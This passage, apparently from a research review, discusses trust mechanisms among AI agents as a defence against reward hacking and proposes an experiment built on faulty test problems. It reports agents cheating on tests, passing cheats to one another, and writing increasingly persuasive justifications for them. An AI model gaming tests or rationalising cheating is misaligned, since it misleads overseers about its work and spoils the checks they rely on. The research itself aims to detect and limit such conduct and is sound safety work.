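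Agents could also base trust on conduct, such as whether another agent keeps its promises or reports its failures. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), negotiating agents are told to ignore their own payoffs and count events in the public record. A program then turns the counts into trust scores, so trust no longer depends directly on reward. On Vaid's problems, a conduct score could credit an agent for reporting the faulty test instead of penalising it for failing.

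Agents may learn to make bad conduct sound justified. Hu and colleagues found that as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed one kind of cheat along a chain, the comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive. It is safer to count events that don't depend on an agent's own account, for example by comparing its claim to have finished a task with an independent check.

Of these options, only trust based on judged results has been tested directly, and that test did not involve reward hacking. A better test would use Vaid's faulty problems and choose which teammates' code each agent sees based on trust. Some groups would base trust on visible test results, and others on hidden tests or conduct. The experimenters could compare how many agents cheat in each group and how much honest work the others lose.
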